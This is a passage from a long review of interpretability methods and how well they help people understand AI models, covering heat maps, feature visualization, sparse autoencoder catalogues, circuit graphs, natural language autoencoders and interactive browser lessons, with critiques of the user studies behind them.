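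The most consistent evidence that heat maps help comes from looking for biases. In experiments by Colin and colleagues in 2022 and Fel and colleagues in 2023, maps helped people predict the mistakes of a classifier that relied on a misleading cue, and learn how a classifier distinguished two very similar kinds of leaf. In the same experiments, the maps showed no benefit when the classifier kept confusing two similar species of fox, presumably because they looked almost identical whether it was right or wrong.

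A map can expose a bias if the misleading cue is in a particular place in the input, like the word "lawyer" in a tenant's letter, but other faults can't be located this way. In a 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues that Müller reviewed, maps made people more realistic about models that relied on misleading cues, but not about models with wrong labels in their training data or with randomised weights. In those cases, people tended to ignore the maps and judge by the labels. Even when a model was biased, maps made people less willing to recommend it but did not lead them to reject it outright.

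Heat maps can also help people learn a subject. In studies from 2018 and 2023, learners practising difficult visual distinctions received maps as feedback and later did better on a test. But the test covered knowledge of the subject, and someone who learns from a map to tell two birds apart may still not know when the classifier will fail.

More recent experiments have often tested whether people can read a display, rather than whether it is faithful to the model. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) asked 200 people which object a heat map was about. *ConEx* (2026), which combines heat maps with recognisable concepts, asked 58 people to describe the concepts and measured how much their descriptions agreed.

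### Pictures made to excite a neuron

A saliency map covers one photograph at a time, while feature visualization is a way to show what a single unit of a network responds to in general. A unit here means one neuron, or a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. The software creates an artificial picture that makes the unit as active as possible, in the hope that people will recognise the pattern.

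It starts with random noise and calculates a gradient for each pixel, this time for the unit's activation f and not for the final score. Then it changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats:

x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

Here η sets the size of each step. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that this method finds only a local maximum, like a walker who always goes uphill and may stop on a small hill. Different starting images can therefore lead to different pictures for the same unit.

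A picture optimised to activate a neuron usually looks like noise unless researchers constrain it. They make it clearer by blurring it, penalising sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or shifting and rotating it between optimisation steps. The picture might then show a dog's face or a pattern of feathers, but it partly reflects those choices, and a viewer can't tell which parts come from the network.

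### Why ordinary photographs did better

An alternative to artificial images is to show people real photographs that strongly excite the unit. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) included such photographs only as a baseline. The study used units in GoogLeNet, a Google classifier from 2014. Participants looked at a set of artificial or real reference images for a unit, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. They were right 82% of the time with artificial images and 92% with photographs, and they were also faster and more confident with photographs.

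Experts did no better than lay people. Using units that earlier researchers had selected for their clear pictures didn't help much either. The first experiment had only ten participants and the second had 23, but later studies with far more people supported the main result.

Advocates of artificial pictures argued that these should isolate what excites a unit. In photographs, dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so people cannot tell which one excites the unit. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this argument with 323 crowd workers. They saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different area, and chose the copy they thought would excite the unit more.

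| Task | Artificial pictures | Real photographs | No reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more exciting of two photographs | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
| The same, with a single reference image | 65% | 73% | not tested |
| Choose the patch that matters less | 67% | 66% to 67% | 60% |

Artificial pictures gave no clear advantage even on the task that should have suited them best. People who had no information about the unit and relied on common sense were still right 60% of the time (last column), perhaps because they assumed that a patch over the main object would matter most.

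### Nine classifiers and a harder question

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the first task to nine classifiers and 767 units, and collected more than 130,000 responses. Photographs helped more than artificial pictures for every classifier. With photographs, people scored about 80%, and none of the newer classifiers was easier to understand than GoogLeNet.

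Those scores came from the easiest possible version of the task, in which one photograph activated the unit more than almost any other and one activated it least. For two classifiers, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task slightly harder by choosing less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activity. Accuracy dropped sharply with real reference images and fell close to chance with artificial ones.

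This matters for anyone who browses features by their strongest examples, as the pharmacist does with her catalogue. Those examples may let her recognise other extreme cases but leave her unable to say what a feature does with ordinary text. Including passages where the feature is moderately or weakly active could help.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) found in *Don't trust your eyes* that ordinary networks process the artificial pictures very differently from natural images, so the pictures are not a dependable guide to how a network handles photographs.

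### What has followed

One response has been to make the pictures more realistic. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a picture until activations throughout the network are distributed much as they are for real images that strongly activate the unit, instead of pushing the unit's activation as high as possible. It also gives less weight to activations that don't affect the unit, such as those for the grass behind an animal. In the paper's user study, people found the results easier to understand than pictures from earlier methods. But the method needs a collection of real images, and Borowski and colleagues' result suggests that showing people those images may work just as well.

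Another response has been to use pictures to explain something other than individual neurons. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so no single picture describes it well. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) criticises the earlier studies for testing only individual neurons, and instead uses features extracted by a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which more often represent one concept each. It also objects to asking people to choose between two photographs, because they can sometimes find the answer by ruling out the other option, and how often this works differs between classifiers. The comparison of nine classifiers may therefore be less reliable than the finding that photographs beat artificial pictures within each one.

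In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants saw real images instead of artificial pictures and described concepts in their own words instead of making a forced choice. For each feature, they saw five images that strongly excited it, with scores showing which areas mattered. After describing the concept, they tried to simulate the feature's activity. The researchers tested only two features, one that responded to bare branches and one that responded to bodies of water, because those two together took people 25 minutes on average. At that pace, one person would need 2,500 hours to go through 12,000 features.

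## Catalogues of features and circuits, and the text written to explain them

Public catalogues avoid those 2,500 hours by having a language model describe each feature. The descriptions are short enough for anyone to read and search, so a visitor may look at nothing else. An auditor who relies on them needs to know how closely each description matches what the feature does.

Earlier catalogues used pictures. Researchers at Google and OpenAI published Activation Atlas in 2019. They ran a million photographs through an image classifier, arranged the activations on a flat map, and filled each cell with an artificial picture of the average activation there. OpenAI Microscope followed in 2020 with pictures for the neurons of eight image classifiers. Visitors had to work out what the pictures meant themselves. Both projects relied on artificial pictures, which were less helpful than ordinary photographs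 in later experiments. The atlas was also distorted, as any flat map is.

### How software builds a catalogue page

Neuronpedia, a free website that opened in 2023, has pages for features from many language models. Most of the features come from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that researchers train on a model's activations. As Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, explain, a sparse autoencoder converts an activation h into a much longer list of numbers z, then uses z to rebuild the activation:

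z = f(W₁h + b₁)

h′ = W₂z + b₂

The autoencoder learns W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ during training. In the simplest version, f replaces negative numbers with zero. Each position in z is one feature, and z is often at least 32 times as long as h, so an activation of 4,000 numbers would have 128,000 features. Training brings h′ close to h and penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once. The activation for "tablets" might become a combination of just sixty features. With so many features available and so few in use at a time, researchers hope each will stand for one concept.

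The software then runs a large collection of text through the model and records how active each feature is at every token. The page shows the passages with the strongest activations, and a language model reads them and writes a label. Hanna and colleagues describe sorting the activations into bands by strength and sampling passages from each band. Such a page would also show the pharmacist where her feature is only weakly active.

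On one Neuronpedia page, GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled a feature from Gemma 2B, a small Google model, "phrases related to clarity or cleanliness". The page draws on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each. Neuronpedia labelled a feature from Llama 3.3 70B with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but drew on only 10,000 passages, or 1.28 million tokens. If a drug's name appears once in ten million tokens of ordinary text, there is an 88% chance that those 10,000 passages don't contain it. The label for a feature that responds to the name would then describe whatever else the feature responded to.

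Labels can also change while the feature stays the same. Neuronpedia has updated its automatic labels for Gemma Scope, a large set of features from Google's Gemma models. An auditor who quotes a label should therefore record when it was written and by which model.

### How researchers score a label

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI tested labels by simulation. A language model sees only the label and a passage, and guesses how active the unit will be at each token. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. Here is an invented example for feature 4,417, with two possible labels:

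| | Take | two | tablets | after | meals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 2 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 | |
| Guess from "how many pills to take" | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Guess from "medicine" | 2 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 0.37 |

A simpler test, called detection, requires predicting only whether the unit is active anywhere in a passage. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% accuracy on this test for AI-written descriptions of neurons, when the passages that did not activate the neuron were random text. Few random passages mention medicine, so the vague label "medicine" might do nearly as well as the precise one. The test would be harder if it included near misses, such as passages about the price of a drug or a recipe with two eggs.

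Accuracy of 95% can also be too low for finding rare cases. Suppose a feature is active in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of the active passages and 95% of the inactive ones. It flags 95 active passages and 4,995 inactive ones, so the feature is active in fewer than 2% of the passages it flags.

Tigges and colleagues also tested descriptions by their effect on the model's output. They switched off a neuron, measured how much worse the model's predictions became, and then replaced the neuron's real activations with guesses based on its description. For strong activations, the guesses recovered 73% of the recoverable performance. This test is better evidence for an auditor than detection, because a description does well only if it captures the activations that affect the output. However, Hanna and colleagues describe the best way to evaluate labels as an open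 question.

### The neuron that adds "John"

A label can accurately describe what activates a neuron but leave out what the neuron does next. In the part of each layer that updates each token's list of numbers separately, each neuron computes one number, its activation a, and adds a × w to the list, where w is a list of numbers that stays the same for every input.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neuron makes the token "John" more likely both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Someone who saw only the passages might conclude that it had two unrelated functions, one in computer security and one in scripture, rather than this shared one. The automated description covers only when the neuron activates and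 doesn't mention John, so a search for "John" would not find it.

The omission could matter more for a feature like the pharmacist's. A feature labelled "dosage instructions" might make the chatbot more likely to add a warning, or make it sound more certain. A hospital would want to know which, but the page would show the same passages either way.

The John neuron also adds the opposite of w in these cases, because its activation is negative. A page that listed only the highest activations would leave out the passages about John.

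Some catalogue pages include information about output. A Neuronpedia page for another feature lists "liness" and "clean" among the tokens it makes more likely, and "yip" and "sson" among those it makes less likely. These lists show only the feature's direct effect, which later layers may change. In *ESM-C layer 60 manifolds*, tdooms-goodfire maps features of a protein model and includes a note above the maps that the labels are "not causal claims".

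### Circuit graphs

A catalogue page describes one feature across many texts, while a circuit graph shows how the features active on a single prompt influence one another and the output. Hanna and colleagues built circuit-tracer, free software that calculates these graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters. People can also use it through Neuronpedia without writing code.

The software uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict what a layer's neurons will add to a token's list of numbers instead of rebuilding the list. It runs a prompt, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", notes which features are active, and selects the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller number covers 95% of the probability.

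The software then calculates how much each feature directly affects each later one. Changing one feature normally changes the attention weights too, which complicates the calculation, so the software holds those weights fixed at their values for this prompt, along with the numbers each layer uses to rescale its input. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features and tokens. If a feature for Michael Jordan has an activation of 5 and a connection of 0.6 to a feature for basketball, it contributes 3 to the basketball feature's input.

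The full graph is too dense to read, so the software prunes it. In Hanna and colleagues' example, it keeps enough features to account for 80% of the total influence on the output, and enough connections to account for 95%. If five features had 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the influence, it would keep the first three. A user who lowers the thresholds gets a simpler graph but may lose a weak influence that matters, such as a rule that slightly shifts the probability on this prompt but decides the answer on another.

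The interface has four panes. The first shows the whole graph. Clicking a feature shows its strongest connections in the second pane and the passages that activate it most in the third. In the fourth, users build their own smaller graph by pinning features, grouping those that seem to have the same function, and naming the groups. The finished diagram depends on these choices, so two people could draw different circuits from the same graph.

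Users can check their interpretation by changing a feature and running the model again. For example, if a group of pinned features represents basketball, switching it off should make the model less likely to output "basketball". In one demonstration, Hanna and colleagues set feature 3,829 in layer 8 to an activation of 5 at one token and recalculate the output.

The graph has two important gaps. It treats attention weights as fixed, so it can show that information moved from "Jordan" to "of", but not why the model moved it. Neuronpedia has since announced a version of circuit tracing that includes attention. Second, anything the transcoders fail to reproduce appears as error nodes with no interpretation. If much of the influence comes from these nodes, the graph may miss the mechanism that produced the answer.

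This error can be large. Bushnaq (2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*) estimated that when a sparse autoencoder's output replaced the real activations at one layer, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Newer autoencoders may do better, but an interface should still show users how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes.

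### Neurons or learned features

Researchers adopted learned features because single neurons seemed too confusing to catalogue. In a 2023 study of a small model, Anthropic's raters gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most lenient measure.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, built its early products on learned features. It released a browser for the features of Llama 3, described in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, and later an interactive map of features from Llama 3.3 70B. It withdrew the browser in February 2026, and that autumn its researchers argued that neurons had been readable all along.

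In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling them its two poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata suggests that many apparently unrelated jobs grew out of one another during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

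Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditor includes. A neuron that detects the Titanic also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines, and people could disagree about whether that is one job or three.

The November paper by Tigges and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and came with a public atlas of neurons. In this model, a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons, called experts. When Tigges and colleagues set all but the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They found that most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others.

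Two other groups reached compatible results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits built from neurons need no more components than circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. In a second post, they reported that neurons help auditors find hidden behaviours.

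inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied by measuring 23 models. They allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many neurons each model had to keep per token. Across Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. They also noted that the 7.8% left out an expert that is always on. Once they counted it, Goodfire's model kept about 18% of its active neurons.

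These counts are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one function, but they mean that nobody could read every page relevant to a single token, even if every label were perfect. A circuit for one answer can be much smaller because it only has to account for that answer, not for everything that affects the model's predictions.

Another objection, made in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), is that how interpretable neurons look depends on the prompts researchers use. A neuron or learned feature may seem to have a single function on ordinary web pages but do something else on the unusual prompts that interest an auditor.

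New evidence also supports learned features. Critics have long complained that a sparse autoencoder finds different features when researchers change its size, or even just its random starting point. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained autoencoders of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary. When they trained on five different collections of text, each pair of dictionaries shared 26% to 59% of their features.

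Peng and colleagues explain the overlap with an analogy to vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might save a word by inventing "sidewalktree", but would then struggle to describe a tree on its own. Separate words are more efficient, so different dictionaries should tend to contain the same ones. If so, larger autoencoders should recover more of the concepts a model really uses.

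The overlap is still too low for an auditor to treat a catalogue as the definitive list of a model's concepts. About 30% of the features in the smaller dictionary were missing from at least one larger one, and changing the text removed at least 41%. A neuron catalogue avoids this problem because neurons are part of the model, so two auditors always see the same units, though perhaps with different labels.

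The two sides also study partly different things. Peng and colleagues analysed embeddings from two models that convert whole texts into lists of numbers, while Goodfire analysed neurons inside the layers of a model that generates text. Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, arguing that models pack extra concepts into the lists of numbers passed between layers, but not into the neurons. If that is right, a complete catalogue would need neurons for the calculations inside a layer and learned features for the lists between layers.

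### ELIA's written explanations

Even with short labels, a visitor still has to work out what a whole graph means. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that adds written explanations. The model under study is OLMo-2, with 7 billion parameters. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives a picture of each display and a summary of its numbers, and writes a few paragraphs explaining them.

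ELIA has three displays. A heat map shows how much each word in the prompt influenced each word in the answer. A 3D map made with PCA compares the prompt with 120 kinds of task, such as naming capitals or detecting spam, each represented by the average activation of five example prompts. The third display is a circuit graph.

ELIA's graph uses a transcoder with only 512 features per layer, whereas OLMo-2's activations are 4,096 numbers long. Researchers normally use far more features than there are numbers in an activation, so that each feature can be specific. In one example, features in several layers have labels such as "country-related terms" and "country-related phrases". Switching off the features in a graph changed the output much more than switching off random ones, so the graphs do contain features that matter, even if their labels are vague.

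ELIA also checks its explanations. Qwen splits its own text into separate claims. Ordinary code compares the claims about numbers with the data, and Qwen evaluates the more general claims under fixed rules to keep it from just approving its own work. In total, 628 of 667 claims passed, with rates from 86.8% to 100% depending on the type of explanation.

A claim can count as verified in those percentages without anyone testing its most important part. According to one explanation, the word "of" connected "capital" to "France" and ensured that the model answered "Paris". The checker marked this as verified because the score for "of" was above a threshold. That score is evidence that "of" had some influence, but it doesn't show how "of" helped.

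The test was even easier for general claims. Qwen wrote that the early layers "lay the groundwork" by recognising key terms and basic syntax. The checker, also Qwen, approved this partly because it matched the general principle that early layers handle syntax. A claim that would be approved for almost any model and prompt gives an auditor no information about this particular model or prompt. Qwen had also written the feature labels, so a match between a claim and a label showed only that Qwen was consistent.

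### What ELIA's user study supports

Eighteen computer science undergraduates used all three displays for about an hour, then answered three multiple-choice questions on each. The average score was 0.95 out of 1 for students with the least experience of language models, 0.98 for those with some experience, and 1.00 for those with the most. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30 and not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the written explanations helped close the gap between novices and experts.

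The scores are too close to the maximum to support that conclusion. With nine questions, an average of 0.95 means about one mistake for every two novices. Experts could hardly have done better, so a large difference in understanding would not have shown up. Eighteen people are also too few to rule out a correlation, since the data are compatible with any value from about −0.2 to 0.7.

Nobody used ELIA without the written text, so the text may not be the reason for the high scores. The questions may have been easy, or the students may have learned enough from the displays. The students also often relied on the facilitator for context, which someone using the website at home could not do. Computer science undergraduates may be new to language models, but they are not typical of the public.

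Students in Eidt and Feldhus's study rated the 3D map and the circuit page more highly than the heat map. Eidt and Feldhus also report a clear preference for interactive displays over static ones, but the heat map was interactive too, and nobody compared an interactive display with a static version of the same display. The ratings show only that students preferred some kinds of analysis to others.

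The students' comments may be more useful to designers. Many felt overwhelmed when a display showed too much at once, especially the main circuit graph, and asked for summaries and more guidance. To test the claims about non-experts, researchers could give people outside computing the same circuit in three versions: a static picture with text, an interactive graph with text, and an interactive graph alone. Participants would predict what the model does when someone switches off a feature, a task hard enough that few would get everything right.

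### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (2026) replace the list of features in an ordinary autoencoder with text. One language model receives an activation and describes it in English. A second model uses only that description to reconstruct the activation, and training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. Neuronpedia added the method to its website in May 2026, so people can try it in a browser.

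This round trip provides a check that doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of the text. A common way to score such a reconstruction is

1 − ‖h − h′‖² / ‖h − m‖²

where h is the original activation, h′ is the rebuilt one, m is the average activation, and ‖ ‖² means adding up the squared differences. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. If h is (3, 1, −2), h′ is (2, 1, −2) and the average is all zeros, the score is 1 − 1/14, or 0.93.

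The rebuilder receives only the text, so a high score shows that the text contains a lot of information about the activation. ELIA's statement about early layers applies equally well to every prompt, so it would not help to rebuild the activation.

A description can score highly and still contain false sentences. Suppose the housing office's letter sorter is processing a letter about a gas leak from a 25-year-old tenant, and the writer produces "an elderly tenant reports a gas leak". The mistake may barely affect the score, because the rebuilder can recover most of the activation from "gas leak" and may have learned to ignore the tenant's age.

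The words may not have their ordinary meanings either. During training, the pair could come to use "elderly" to mean that a letter mentions a lawyer. The rebuilder would then reproduce the activation accurately from a description that misleads human readers. Starting with models that already know English makes such a code less likely, but researchers could not detect one from the score alone. They can look for one by paraphrasing the description. If "an old tenant" leads to a much worse reconstruction than "an elderly tenant", the exact wording probably carried hidden information.

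The text may also fail to recover the part that matters. A description that scores 0.85 could cover the letter's topic, tone and length but leave out the lawyer, because the score measures the size of each difference, not its effect on the verdict. An auditor who finds no mention of a lawyer therefore can't conclude that the model has no rule about lawyers.

The writer may also add its own inferences. If it recognises that an activation comes from a complaint, it might write that the model "considers the tenant unreasonable", because people often react to complaints that way. The rebuilder could use that sentence to recognise a complaint and rebuild the activation accurately, whether or not the sorter represents any such judgement. The title of Šekrst and Geld's paper similarly describes these autoencoders as identifying without explaining.

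Finally, an accurate description of an activation does not show whether later layers use the information. To find out, an auditor could change "a tenant with a lawyer reports a gas leak" to "a tenant with a dentist reports a gas leak", rebuild an activation from each sentence, and insert each one into the sorter. Both activations would contain reconstruction errors, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing the edited one with the original. If the verdict changes from routine to urgent, and the same happens with other letters, the auditor has evidence that the sorter uses the mention of a lawyer.

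## Lessons and experiments that run in the browser

Beginners can now run experiments on a language model of their choice in a web browser, similar to those of an auditor who swaps one activation for another and checks whether the model's verdict changes. Designers of these interactive lessons hope that people will understand a model better by operating it than by only reading about it. The evidence for this is mixed, partly because most trials compare lessons that differ in many ways besides interactivity.

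### The same lesson with and without the controls

Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Like a Scientist*, came closest to a clean comparison. They divided 605 adults into three groups. One group worked through an explorable explanation from Google, another read the same text as a PDF without the simulations, and the third had no lesson. Each person covered one of four topics: fairness, diversity, the assumptions built into datasets, or language models. In the interactive lesson on datasets, readers could change how the categories were defined and watch the classifications change. In the language model lesson, they could hide a word in a sentence, see which words a model suggested for the gap, and alter the rest of the sentence.

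All participants answered questions about realistic cases before and after. One case described a technology company that screens job applications with software trained on ten years of earlier applications. Participants had to say what could go wrong and choose remedies.

The interactive group improved significantly on three of the four topics, but people who had no lesson often improved too. On datasets, the interactive group's average rose from 0.53 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average without a lesson rose from 0.46 to 0.58. Most of the interactive group's gain must have come from something other than the lesson, such as practice on the first set of questions. On diversity, the interactive group gained 0.12 and the group without a lesson gained 0.08. Only the first gain was statistically significant (p = 0.06 for the second), which can make the groups look more different than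 they are, since their gains differ by only 0.04.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the groups directly, using a regression that adjusted for each person's first score. PDF readers finished 0.01 below the interactive group and people without a lesson finished 0.04 below it, but neither gap was significant. With a standard error of 0.03, the interactive version could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.05 worse than the PDF to 0.07 better, so a large average benefit from the interactive controls is unlikely, at least for these lessons and questions. Each format may still have helped more with some skills. The interactive group gained more at choosing remedies for a lack of diversity (0.21 against 0.12 for the PDF), while PDF readers gained more at spotting problems with datasets (0.33 against 0.19).

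Scores on the questions about language models fell in all three groups. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these models are harder to grasp because they are probabilistic and less intuitive, and that learners may need more guidance. But scores also fell among people who had no lesson that could have confused them. A simpler explanation is that the second set of questions was harder than the first, in which case the drop would be weak evidence about the lesson's effect.

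After the interactive lesson on language models, people's average rating of their own AI literacy rose from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5, although their answers had not improved. A designer who collected only these ratings would have concluded that the lesson worked.

### Transformer Explainer

*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) teaches how a transformer works, the design of stacked layers and attention that most chatbots use. The user's browser downloads a small version of GPT-2 and runs it on whatever text the user types. The lesson has had over 490,000 users.

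The text enters on the left of the screen, and the probabilities of the next token appear on the right. Between them, coloured bands represent each token's list of numbers as it passes through the model, widening where the list is longer. The bands split into queries, keys and values at the attention step and rejoin afterwards. Queries are blue and keys are red, so the scores from multiplying them are purple. The screen shows one layer and one attention head at a time, and users page through the others. Clicking on the attention step opens an animation of the arithmetic.

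Users can also change how the software picks the next token. One slider sets the temperature, which people often describe as a creativity setting. The software divides every token's score by the temperature before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a probability of 67% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the scores double and its probability rises to 87%. At 2, the scores halve and it drops to 51%, so the software picks the other two more often. By moving the slider, users can see that temperature changes how strongly the software favours the top token but keeps the tokens in the same order.

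Cho and colleagues tested the tool on 90 people who said they knew little about generative AI but wanted to learn. A third used the tool, a third read a popular illustrated blog post about GPT-2, and a third watched a popular 3Blue1Brown video series. They had up to 45 minutes, then answered seven multiple-choice questions. People who used the tool answered 73.3% correctly, significantly more than either of the other groups (p = 0.021 for both comparisons). The researchers tested only whether the tool group did better. Allowing for a difference in either direction doubles the p-values to 0.042, just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

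The video group rated their understanding about as highly as the tool's users did, but scored lower on the quiz. One viewer rated their own understanding 4 out of 5 but said, "When I got to the quiz, I didn't really remember the details."

The researchers recruited 128 people and excluded 38 (30%). They dropped anyone who got fewer than two of three easy questions about the material right, rushed through the quiz, or spent five minutes or less actively using the material. These rules remove people who took the money and did nothing, but they also remove people who tried and got lost, whom a designer would want to count. The easy questions differed by group (tool users, for example, had to give the range of the temperature slider), so the filter may have been stricter for some groups. The result applies to motivated learners, not to curious visitors who close the page after three minutes.

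Even for those learners, the trial cannot show that operating the model helped, because the tool, the blog post and the videos also differed in their drawings, wording and order. Users rated the guided text, a card that leads them through the display in 20 steps, above all other features. Cho and colleagues added it after an earlier test in which 74% of 145 people preferred the tool to a blog post, but some did not know what to look at first. Tool users did comparatively badly on the one part of the model that had no interactive element. This is some evidence that the controls matter, though that part may be harder to understand.

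The two trials are compatible because they made different comparisons. A carefully guided interactive lesson can work better than a popular blog post or video, but people learned about as much from a lesson when researchers removed the interactive parts and kept the text.

### Reading a middle layer as words

Transformer Explainer teaches the steps of the calculation. It is less useful for finding out at what point the model, given a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, starts to connect it with Paris. Users can investigate that with PatchLens, which displays the sentence as a grid of words and uses two research techniques, the logit lens and activation patching.

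The logit lens borrows the model's own last step. The model stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. To score a token as the next word, it multiplies the last layer's activation by that token's list, number by number, and adds up the products. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

probabilities = softmax(W h)

Here h is the activation and W is the table of all the tokens' lists. The logit lens applies the same calculation to an activation from an earlier layer. An invented example, with activations only two numbers long and a vocabulary of three words, shows how the reading can change between layers for the last token of "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of":

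| Token and its list | Layer 20, activation (2, 1) | Last layer, activation (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| France (3, 1) | score 7, 73% | score 7, 5% |
| Paris (2, 2) | score 6, 27% | score 10, 95% |
| Rome (−1, 1) | score −1, under 1% | score 3, under 1% |

The score for "France" is the same in both layers, but its probability falls sharply because the score for "Paris" has risen. When a word fades from the grid, then, its own score may not have changed.

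In the middle of the model, some cells in the grid show words associated with the text so far rather than drafts of the next word. This happens because the lens lists the words whose stored numbers best fit the activation. In the real example, the activation for "Tower" at layer 20 gives "France" first, although "France" is unlikely to come right after "The Eiffel Tower".

In the early layers, the words often seem unrelated to the sentence. The table W is meant for the last layer, and earlier layers may arrange their information differently. Corrected versions, such as the tuned lens, have to be fitted separately for each model. Lincroft and colleagues accepted less accurate readings and chose the plain version for PatchLens because it works on any model and uses only calculations that the model itself performs.

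### What one patch proves

To find out whether the model uses what the lens shows, PatchLens users can try activation patching, which takes three runs:

1. The model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and predicts "Paris". The software saves the activation for "Tower" at layer 20.
2. The model processes "The Colosseum is in the city of" and predicts "Rome".
3. The model processes the Colosseum sentence again. At layer 20, the software replaces the activation for "um", the last piece of "Colosseum", with the one it saved for "Tower". The remaining layers run as usual, and the model now predicts "Paris".

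The user does all this by dragging a cell from one grid to the other. A third grid appears underneath and shows the new run, with colours marking the inserted cell and the cells it changed. The changes spread only to later layers and later tokens.

The experiment shows that replacing this activation was enough to change the answer from "Rome" to "Paris" in this sentence. The activation must therefore have contained information that distinguishes the two landmarks, and later layers must have used it. When the software made the swap, the activations for "is in the city of" had already been through 20 layers in a sentence about the Colosseum, so the token "of" could only have received the new information through attention in the layers after that.

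The patch does not prove that the information was only in that place, or that the same place matters in other sentences. It also does not identify which part of the activation affected the output. Lincroft and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the learner establishes that the output depended on the words read in the cell. The software copies the whole activation, which is thousands of numbers long, and "France" and "Paris" are only the most legible part of it. The output would be "Paris" whether the activation represented the city directly or represented the Eiffel Tower and later layers computed its location.

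The user could help separate these possibilities with a second patch, inserting the same activation into "The Colosseum was completed in the year". If the answer changed to 1889, when the Eiffel Tower opened, the activation must have carried more information about the landmark than just its city.

Researchers usually patch each token at each layer in turn. For a ten-token sentence in the largest Llama 3.1 model, that would take 1,260 patched runs. PatchLens allows only one patch at a time. Some early testers asked to make several at once, but the designers refused, to keep the idea simple.

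Google's Patchscopes explorable, an earlier browser lesson from 2024 on the same kind of experiment, gives readers less freedom. It explains how researchers insert an activation into a separate prompt, written so that the model's continuation reveals what the activation contains. It presents three case studies, including one in which researchers correct a model's mistake on a question that needs two steps of reasoning. The visualizations are interactive, but the examples are fixed, so readers cannot test the method on their own sentences.

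### Thirteen philosophy students

PatchLens grew out of a workshop in which thirteen philosophy graduate students, none with a background in machine-learning research, used the logit lens on a smaller Llama model. They worked in a notebook, a document that mixes text with code.

Nine of the ten students who finished found something potentially interesting. One typed "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" to look for stereotypes. "Steward" ranked highly in the middle layers, but the model's final output was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student could not tell what this implied about the model in general, and one prompt is too little evidence to do so.

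The students had some difficulties that a specialist might not expect. Ten of the thirteen knew little or nothing about heat maps, the usual way to present logit lens results. Many were confused that the model predicts a next token at every position, not only at the end, and discussing this took up much of the session. Others could think of a question but struggled to turn it into an experiment. The logit lens works best when a sentence has one obvious next token, which most ordinary writing lacks. Several students also wanted to change something in the model and see what happened, not just look at it.

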